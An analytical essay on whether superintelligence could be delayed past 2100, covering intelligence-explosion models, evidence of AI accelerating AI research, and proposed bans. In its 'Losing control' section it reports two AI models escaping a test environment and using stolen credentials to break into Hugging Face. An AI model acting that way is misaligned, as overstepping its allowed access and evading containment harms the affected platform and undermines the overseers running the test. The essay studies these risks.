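In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC tests, argued that a better brain alone would soon be limited by its surroundings. In his view, most of what we call human intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, and the tools and knowledge of a whole civilisation. A baby with Einstein's brain born 10,000 years ago would not have discovered relativity. Chollet added that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and better-educated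 scientists, yet its progress has been roughly steady while the number of scientists has grown exponentially.

The argument about surroundings is less convincing now. Language models learn from a large part of what people have written and can use many of civilisation's tools. Companies also run huge numbers of copies, which is more like adding a country full of workers than giving one person a better brain. The argument about science is harder to answer, because Bloom and his colleagues found much the same thing.

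The economist Robin Hanson thinks the number of scientists will fall, because women in most rich countries have fewer than the 2.1 children each needed to keep the population steady. At 1.5 children per woman, each generation is about 71% as large as the one before, and after three generations 36% of the population is left. Hanson argues that a shrinking population would have fewer researchers and a smaller market for inventions, so innovation could stall for generations, until groups with high birth rates had grown enough to reverse the decline.

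Falling birth rates would probably have little effect on AI progress for most of this century. The projections Thorstad cites show world population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100 and possibly falling after that. Only about one person in 800 is a researcher, so countries could also train many more. Falling birth rates could easily extend a delay from 2090 to 2200, but they would be unlikely to cause the delay until 2090. They also matter only if people still do most of the research.

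### When AI does the research

The usual reply to Hanson, and to Bloom and his colleagues, is that AI can supply the extra researchers. A single large data centre may already have enough computing power to run hundreds of thousands of human-level minds, and better software would let it run more. Thorstad answers that the fishing-out of easy ideas is "a feature of problems, not agents", so machines would face it too. That is true, but a thousand researchers can still solve more hard problems than ten can. The pace of progress therefore depends on whether the number of researchers grows faster than the problems get harder.

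Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this precise in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Let *r* be the number of times that software doubles in efficiency when the total research done so far doubles. The calculation then goes like this:

1. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.
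2. The next doubling of efficiency requires 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last one.
3. Twice as many researchers do this work, so it takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long.

If *r* is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last and progress explodes, whereas below 1 each doubling is slower and progress fades. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to become a thousand times as efficient |
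|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 89% | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 100% | 10 years |
| 2/3 | 141% | 75 years |
| 1/2 | 200% | about 1,000 years |

A fairly modest change in *r*, from 1.2 to two thirds, turns six years into a delay past 2100, and nobody knows *r* that accurately. Algorithms for training AI have recently become about three times as efficient each year, which is 1.6 doublings. If research effort means the number of researchers, and that doubles each year, *r* is 1.6. If it means computing power, which has grown about fourfold a year at OpenAI, *r* is 0.8. These two values are on opposite sides of the threshold. Davidson has put the most likely value slightly above 1, with a wide range on both sides. He also expects *r* to fall as software approaches the best that is physically possible, so even a real explosion would eventually end.

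An *r* below 1 also doesn't imply a long delay unless chips stop improving. If computing power grows 30% a year and *r* is one half, software efficiency eventually grows 30% a year too, and increases a thousandfold in about 26 years. With *r* at one third, roughly the figure for the American economy, that takes about 53 years. For it to take more than 74 years, *r* would have to be below about a quarter. The case for a delay is stronger if a thousandfold gain in efficiency wouldn't be enough for superintelligence, which is quite possible because extra computing power seems to add so little intelligence.

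### Waiting for experiments

Eth and Davidson's calculation treats research as thinking, but AI researchers also spend much of their time running experiments. Testing a new training method requires training a model with it, which uses chips. A million extra researchers sharing the same chips would spend most of their time waiting to use them. If those researchers were AI systems, they would also need some of the chips to run.

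Better researchers would get more out of the same chips because they could choose more promising experiments, run them at a smaller scale and stop the failures earlier. The main question is how far clever thinking can replace experiments, and past data don't settle it. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data from leading AI companies. They found that researchers could easily substitute for computing power if small experiments were good enough, but hardly at all if experiments had to grow along with the largest models.

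Small experiments aren't always enough, because some ideas help only in big training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a design that makes training 10% more efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Part of what looks like progress in algorithms would then come from larger training runs, and that part would stop if companies stopped getting more chips. Davidson concludes that this weakens the case for an explosion only slightly, because he guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. The companies haven't published the data needed to check this.

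Much of the progress may have come from better data rather than better algorithms. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025 (*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, 2026). Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it only 3.7 times as efficient. AI can help collect and filter data, but it is less clear that more researchers alone would keep improving it. But the largest models in this comparison used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred-millionth of what the largest training runs use, so the proportions could be very different for those runs.

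METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tested AI models on a research problem where people had already found the easy improvements. In a public contest, volunteers had cut the time needed to train a small language model from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that a further 1% speed-up cost roughly $2,500 in human work. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per attempt to speed up training further. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%. Beyond about $3,300, no model was more cost-effective than people, because the models' returns diminished faster as spending rose.

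This is some of the best direct evidence for diminishing returns in automated research, but companies have released stronger models since. It also compares AI with people, so it provides little evidence about how an AI would compare with a later one.

### Twice the pace at Anthropic

Evidence from Anthropic, a leading AI company, suggests otherwise. The company reported in mid-2026 that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before they had AI. Code output can grow faster than research progress, because coding is only part of a researcher's work. If writing code took half of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast, the researcher would get through work about 1.8 times as fast. In a calculation published in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa used standard economic assumptions to estimate that AI coding tools more than doubled what each researcher could do.

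METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Its best guess, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, was that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

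METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data and computing power, including computing power for experiments. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as finding no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. METR said it wasn't confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

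Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The public evidence is less impressive. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The philosopher Toby Ord also got 1.4, by treating the model Mythos as a one-off jump from an unusually large training run. Rodriguez replies that the test scores weren't METR's main evidence. That may be true, but it leaves outsiders relying on METR's judgement.

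One public detail suggests a bottleneck already exists. Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, yet progress only doubled. They may have been exaggerating. But if AI did part of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the rest must have been about 45% of the original work. Even infinitely fast AI would then raise the overall pace to only 2.2 times the original, unless it also learned to speed up that 45%.

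A doubling also can't show which side of Eth and Davidson's threshold AI is on. A new supply of researchers speeds up progress at first even if *r* is well below 1. The difference appears later, when each doubling in efficiency takes either less or more time than the last. AI at Anthropic was also still mostly assisting people. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish on METR's conclusion that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

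Nearly all the measurements cover tasks that are easy to mark. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found the earlier acceleration that came with reasoning models on three of its four measures. On the fourth, where models had only five attempts at each program and no outside tools, progress was steady. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that research inside OpenAI is messier than any benchmark. The length of task that AI could reliably complete there grew much more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts implied. If AI can't speed up messy work, that work could be the bottleneck that METR didn't find.

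### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

In pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, developers train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. The model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts text that it hasn't seen. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing the company's major mathematical results. Assuming the usual natural logarithm, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty about the next piece of text was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely options, and the later model's to a choice among 2.1.

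*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Diminishing returns would lead one to expect a slowdown instead, since each further reduction in loss normally takes a larger multiple of computing power than the last.

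AI probably didn't cause most of the change. OpenAI mainly credits long-term research and investment in computing power, and automation to a lesser extent, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. The commenter gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then got the delayed gains all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. This explanation fits the record well, since Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If gw is right, the average slope over the whole period is a better guide to the future than the slope since February.

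Loss can't keep falling at the recent rate for long. Starting from 0.76, a fall of 0.156 a year would reach zero in about five years, and a loss of zero would mean predicting every word of unseen text with certainty. The real floor is higher, and OpenAI doesn't know where it is. Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly near the floor, but thinks each small reduction there will bring a larger leap in intelligence. If he is right, loss is a poor test of diminishing returns, because a slowdown in loss could accompany either faster or slower progress in intelligence.

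Loss also leaves out much of what makes models capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own record in reply and stressed that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of capability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either, with a loss of 0.876, but scored 137, below o1.

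In the years when pretraining barely improved, OpenAI's models kept getting better through another method. Returns to a single method can fall sharply without slowing the field, as long as researchers find a new method before the old one stops producing gains. Thorstad could fairly answer that methods are ideas too, so new ones may also become harder to find.

Pachocki thinks AI might find fundamental advances in pretraining. He says an "avalanche" of them is conceivable as soon as 2027, because something similar happened in mathematics once OpenAI's models became good enough. The mathematical results are the best evidence so far about returns beyond human level, since the models didn't stall when they reached the standard of the best mathematicians. But a mathematician can work without a data centre, and Pachocki accepts that AI research depends more on experiments. A proof of the Riemann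 hypothesis also doesn't make the next model better at proving things. An intelligence explosion needs AI that is better than the best human AI researchers and can use that advantage to build a still better successor. METR did not find such a system at Anthropic in October 2026.

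## Could people decide not to build it for the rest of the century?

Even if nothing technical stands in the way, people could refuse to build superintelligence. In 2010 Chalmers thought unwillingness, by people or machines, was the obstacle most likely to prevent an intelligence explosion. By the autumn of 2026, a bill to ban superintelligence was before the US Congress, and more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had asked for ways to slow their own industry down. But most of the people who want a slowdown want time to make AI safe. That could take five years or fifty, while a delay past 2100 would have to last 74 years.

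### Dennett's bridge across the Atlantic

In his 2019 debate with Chalmers, Daniel Dennett compared a conscious, autonomous machine to a bridge across the Atlantic, which engineers could build in principle but which would cost far more than it was worth. He preferred intelligent tools that leave the goals and decisions to people.

Dennett gave another reason in *What Can We Do?*, an essay from the same year. People can rely on each other's promises partly because anyone who breaks one has something to lose. Punishment is little threat to a machine with a backup copy, so Dennett thought that such a machine, like Superman, would be too invulnerable to make a credible promise.

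The comparison with a bridge across the Atlantic depends on what people will pay. Nobody is trying to build that bridge, so nobody has to ban it, but companies are already spending enormous sums on AI. Dennett's objection was also to artificial persons, and a superintelligence might not be one. A machine could design drugs, chips and better versions of itself without having feelings. People who followed Dennett's advice could still build a superintelligent tool, and Chalmers expected companies and armies to let such tools act on their own recommendations.

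### Metzinger's moratorium on artificial suffering

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. Conscious machines might suffer, and they could come to far outnumber people. He argues that nobody should risk such a huge and irreversible increase in suffering without very good reasons. Nobody can calculate this risk, because there is no good theory of consciousness, so he proposes that researchers use the time to develop one. He adds that companies could profit from suffering if machines learned faster when failure made them suffer.

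*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) argues that Metzinger's proposed moratorium rests on a category error, a kind of mistake it describes as common in discussions of AI. Metzinger himself concedes the more practical difficulty that research into what suffering is might produce the first machine that suffers.

His ban might not delay superintelligence at all, because he sees no necessary link between intelligence and consciousness. He lists four conditions for suffering, including conscious experience and a sense that the suffering is one's own, and says blocking any one of them would prevent suffering. The ban would then allow a developer who could block one to make the machine as intelligent as they liked.

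The date of 2050 is also half a century before the end of the century. But Metzinger allows for an extension if people still don't understand the risk by then, and philosophers have argued about consciousness for centuries without settling much. If governments decided that any very intelligent machine might be conscious, and waited for an agreed theory before allowing one, they could easily still be waiting in 2100.

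### Losing control, and for what?

The most common reason for not building superintelligence is that people might lose control of it. If a machine could outthink everyone and pursued goals slightly different from the intended ones, its makers might be unable to correct it or switch it off. Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic quoted by CBS News, put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Max Tegmark put the chance of losing control within a few decades at well above 50% if companies race without restraint.

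Recent events have made this worry more concrete. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In November Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

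If people are waiting only because nobody can yet control a superintelligence, their reason for waiting disappears once somebody can. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has a further objection that better engineering wouldn't answer. He said in September that a superintelligence that obeyed its makers would give a tiny group of people more concentrated power than anyone has ever had.

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter for a book on AI ethics, questions the benefits of superintelligence. It grants that human-level AI could be very useful for dangerous jobs and drudgery, and perhaps worth some risk, but argues that more intelligence isn't always more useful. Bats and chimpanzees each have abilities that suit their lives, and a machine that maximized every ability might take so long to calculate a plan for addressing climate change that the plan came too late. To help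 with poverty or climate change, a machine would have to be better than people at particular things, and enthusiasts rarely explain which things or how they would help.

This is a good objection to using far more energy now in the hope that a superintelligence will later fix the climate. It is less convincing about medicine, where the obstacle is often a lack of knowledge. The draft also relies partly on superintelligence being a long way off, so using that part of the argument as a reason to expect a delay would be circular.

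### What waiting costs

Nick Bostrom, best known for warning about superintelligence, now stresses that people would also die while waiting for it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day. At that rate, some 4.6 billion people would die before the end of 2100. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

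In his simplest calculation, he assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. A superintelligence that cured ageing might give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everybody, launching raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

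Waiting makes sense if safety research is reducing the risk. Bostrom's model then gives the best delay as

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *ρ* + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence, 1/40 and 1/1,400. The discount rate, *ρ*, is zero for someone who values a year of life equally whenever it comes. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately. The table applies it to four cases.

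| Risk today | Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay with no discounting | Best delay with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9 years | 11 years |
| 80% | 10% | 14 years | 16 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 76 years |

Without discounting, the best delay is under 40 years whenever today's risk is below 97%, because most of the people the model counts would die during a longer wait. Only the bottom right-hand case gives a delay past 2100. That case assumes an extremely dangerous technology, very slow progress on safety, and people who care much less about the distant future than about the present. In most of the more detailed versions of his model, Bostrom recommends moving quickly until developers have a system they can study, then pausing for months or a few years before using it fully. He expects safety research to progress fastest at that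 stage.

All of this counts only people alive now. Someone who also counts future generations gets a very different answer. If humanity could last another billion years, a 74-year delay would use up less than a ten-millionth of its future, so the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by even one in ten million. Bostrom had argued in 2003 that this reasoning could justify very long delays.

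The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, was appalled that Bostrom's model left out future generations, and he doubts that it reflects what living people want. He thinks few of them would accept even a 1% chance that AI kills them in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. Someone who appears to be Bostrom replied under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong that he wouldn't endorse the paper's moral stance all things considered, but thinks it could be one part of a more complex view.

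Häggström seems right that the paper is a poor guide to policy by itself. But counting future generations supports waiting only as long as waiting makes superintelligence safer. It supports waiting until 2100 only if safety research will still be making useful progress in the 2090s.

### What people are asking for

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories range from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton to Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. They want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and "strong public buy-in" (quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026). Because the prohibition would depend on these conditions rather than a date, it could end in 2035 or never.

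The AI companies began asking for something milder in 2026. In June OpenAI followed Anthropic in calling for an international body that could slow the most advanced AI development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. In July employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down. The programmer Simon Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes "pacing" to mean controlling when developers reach a given level of capability. The signatories didn't ask any company to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of them don't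 want a pause.

Some politicians want action sooner. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree immediately on a pacing framework among themselves. Senator Bernie Sanders had already introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in March, which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws on AI safety.

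The toughest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would ban superintelligence permanently, with up to 20 years in prison for offenders. Companies would face "the corporate death penalty", according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of what the largest training runs of 2026 used.

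The ban would cover systems well below superintelligence in Chalmers's sense. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A court might decide that some existing systems meet the first criterion.

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four principles: people stay in control of AI, developers are open about risks and incidents, independent experts can check their work, and AI benefits the public. Burnham wants the G20 to agree to the compact at a summit in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

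| Proposal | Main demand | How long it would last |
|---|---|---|
| Metzinger's moratorium, 2021 | No research that risks artificial consciousness | Until 2050, or shorter or longer after review |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | No superintelligence | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public accepts it |
| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | Tools for slowing AI down | No slowdown yet |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | No superintelligence, and a pause on advanced AI | Ban permanent; pause until the rules are ready |
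| Manchester Compact, 2026 | Human control, openness and independent checks | No ban or pause |

Of these, only the Act aims to stop superintelligence permanently. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported it, but that it had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. After the November elections, Sanders urged the "new Democratic majority" to pass it, according to Common Dreams. President Trump could still veto it, and the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes him as writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Even if the ban became law, Congress could later repeal it. To last until the end of 2100, it would have to remain in force through 37 Congresses and 19 presidential elections.

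Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, want a worldwide treaty with no end date, but even they seem to favour building it eventually. Bostrom notes that they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help the world prepare.

### How long have other technologies stayed off limits?

Human cloning is the most encouraging precedent. Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, many countries soon banned human cloning, and almost thirty years later there is no confirmed case. But countries gave up very little by banning it. Few people want a clone, and no country would become richer or stronger by making one. The method was also unreliable, since Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts.

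Restraint on germline editing, which changes an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants inherit, failed much sooner. An international summit of scientists declared in December 2015 that using the technique to make babies would be irresponsible. Despite this consensus, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that his small laboratory had done it and that twin girls had been born. A court sent him to prison for three years, which may well have deterred others.

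The treaty against biological weapons has been in force since 1975 and has more than 180 members, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it, signed it, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history until the early 1990s. Armies have still hardly ever used such weapons, partly because germs are hard to aim and can infect the side that releases them. But if a superintelligence were dangerous as soon as it existed, a ban on using it would come too late. A treaty would have to prevent its development, and the Soviet Union broke the ban on developing biological weapons.

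Nuclear power shows that a country can give up a valuable technology for decades. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987 and still has none in operation. Until 2023, no utility in the United States had completed a reactor ordered after 1978. High costs did as much as fear to stop American construction. Other countries, above all China, kept building. Demand can revive a technology that people have rejected. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for its data centres from a reactor due to reopen at Three Mile Island, the site of America's worst nuclear accident.

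Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison in one respect, because countries badly want them. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) describes how the first plan for international control, the Baruch Plan, failed, but governments later agreed to limit tests and the spread of the weapons. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but nine have them today. Bombs require enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and fairly easy for inspectors to track, and advanced AI chips may be similar. But these agreements came after the first bombs were built, and delaying superintelligence would require preventing anyone from building even one.

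None of these restraints is old enough to have lasted 74 years, as a ban on superintelligence would have to do to reach the end of 2100. The oldest agreement, the partial ban on nuclear tests, dates from 1963. If a ban on superintelligence had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 2% chance of lasting that long. With a 2% yearly chance of collapse, it would have a 22% chance, and for an even chance the yearly figure would have to be below 1%.

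### Rivals, profits and cheaper training

The first country to build a superintelligence might gain an enormous advantage, unlike the first to clone a human. The cadets and staff Chalmers met at West Point thought the American government wouldn't prevent superintelligence for this reason. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem among companies, which increasingly agree that a slowdown may be necessary but can't slow down alone without falling behind. Critics of a ban say that if the United States stopped by itself, China would take the lead.

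*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses game theory and finds that whether stopping goes against a country's interests depends mainly on how much harm a loss of control would do. Suppose that winning the race is worth 1 to a country, that losing control does harm of *L* to every country, and that a country racing alone has a 10% chance of losing control. If its rival has stopped, racing is worth 0.9 − 0.1*L*, which is negative when *L* is above 9. A government that thought losing control would mean the end of the nation would therefore stop out of self-interest. But if it expected its rival to race anyway, stopping would remove only part of the danger and would leave the country weaker. So even governments frightened enough to stop need a way to check that the others have stopped.

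Companies have their own reasons to continue. Sanders's office points out that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic each promised to halt or pause development if their safeguards fell behind, but complains that none has taken meaningful steps to do so. That is a little unfair to OpenAI. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its most advanced work after the Hugging Face break-in, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks no company can responsibly continue at full speed for much longer. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, only weeks after disclosing the break-in.

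A ban would also become harder to enforce over time. Limits on computing power are attractive because inspectors can find a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city, but better algorithms keep lowering the computing power needed to train a given system. Suppose a superintelligence would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train with today's algorithms, and governments limit training to 10²⁵. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, developers could get under the limit in about four years. At 30% a year, it would take them about 18 years.

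Even at the slower rate, somebody could train it in a year on a single H100 by around 2066, and companies already own millions of these chips. If training took 10³⁰ FLOP with today's algorithms, this would be possible by the early 2090s. Regulators could keep lowering the limit, as the Sanders bill allows, but they would then have to police more and more ordinary computers. Yudkowsky and Soares also want to ban research into better algorithms, and a ban that had to last until 2100 would probably have to cover such research. If algorithms improved by only 5% a year, a hundredfold gain would take 94 years. But to enforce a ban on research, governments would have to suppress ideas, which are much easier to hide than data centres.

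### When a pause is shorter or longer than planned

A pause in AI development may delay superintelligence by less time than the pause lasts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) presents a mathematical model of when a company should wait, and notes that if computing power keeps growing, the company will have more computing power when it resumes. Suppose superintelligence would have arrived in 2040, but governments pause AI development from 2027 to 2047. If better chips then let developers do the remaining thirteen years' work in three, superintelligence arrives in 2050, and the twenty-year pause has delayed it by only ten years. Bostrom worries that such a sudden catch-up would also be more dangerous than steady progress, because people would have had no practice at living with weaker systems.

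A pause might also never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps putting it off for another minute. A government could likewise postpone the launch of superintelligence each time the planned date arrived. This could happen even if everyone acted rationally, because if the people in charge are usually healthy enough to expect several more decades of life, each generation may prefer to leave the risk to the next.

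Competition would normally end a refusal to build superintelligence, because somebody would lose patience and go ahead. Bostrom is more concerned about a strictly enforced worldwide agreement, which would leave nowhere for the work to continue. This seems the most plausible way for a refusal to last until 2100. People are unlikely to vote for a 74-year ban, but they might agree to a ten-year one and renew it seven times. The United States and China would both have to join, though, and stay in through wars, elections and changes of regime. Bostrom also warns that a body powerful enough to enforce the agreement could become a step towards global totalitarianism.

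### War and other catastrophes

A disaster could cause a delay that nobody chose. A war over Taiwan might destroy the chip-maker TSMC's factories, and replacing them could easily take a decade. But governments at war also pay for technology that might help them win. The Second World War produced some of the first electronic computers. West Germany and Japan had also rebuilt most of their industry within about ten years of the war's end.

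To stop superintelligence until 2100, a catastrophe would have to do much more lasting damage. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, for example, would have to leave every country unable to make advanced chips for generations. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in a thousand from nuclear war and about one in thirty from engineered pandemics. His figures cover only disasters from which humanity would never recover, so the chance of one that merely set technology back by several decades could be much higher. These rough guesses suggest that catastrophe is a small but not negligible part of the case for delay.

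A smaller disaster could still matter if it changed people's minds. An accident in which AI killed thousands of people might persuade governments to accept the strict worldwide ban they now reject, or it might persuade only some of them. Italians voted against nuclear power about a year and a half after the Chernobyl accident, while neighboring France went on building reactors.

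## What is the case for superintelligence within years or decades?

Many of the people who follow AI most closely expect superintelligence within years or a few decades, provided that no ban or disaster stops the work. Unlike Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, theirs comes with dates, because it starts from measurements. It goes roughly like this:

1. AI's measured abilities are rising quickly.
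2. The money, chips and research behind the rise will keep growing for at least a few more years.
3. AI is taking over the work of improving AI, which should keep progress going or speed it up.
4. Nobody has shown that any barrier lies between present systems and superintelligence.

If each of the four steps has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole chain has about a 41% chance. But a failed step would usually delay superintelligence rather than prevent it permanently. If companies run short of chips, for example, progress slows to the pace at which people build new factories. Superintelligence could therefore fail to arrive by 2030 and still arrive this century.

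### How METR measures time horizons

Much of the evidence for rising abilities comes from the nonprofit METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed judging an AI by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the AI completes half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays professionals to attempt most of them. It averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works, and AI usually finishes the tasks it can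 do several times faster than a person. A thousand one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each do one.

The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to mid-2024. Since then, according to Wiblin, it has doubled about every four months, or eightfold each year. OpenAI's o3, released in spring 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos in May 2026, the best models had reached the top of the test, and METR warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

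The table shows how long the horizon would take to grow from 16 hours to the lengths of three longer kinds of task, counting a year as 2,000 working hours.

| Horizon doubles every | A month's work | A year's work | A 40-year career |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.1 years | 2.3 years | 4.1 years |
| 7 months | 2.0 years | 4.1 years | 7.2 years |
| 2 years | 6.8 years | 14 years | 25 years |
| 6 years | 20 years | 42 years | 74 years |

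Growth would have to slow to about a tenth of the older trend's rate to keep AI from completing a career's worth of programming this century. Growth could slow that much if current methods stall and nobody finds better ones, but METR says it has seen no sign of a slowdown.

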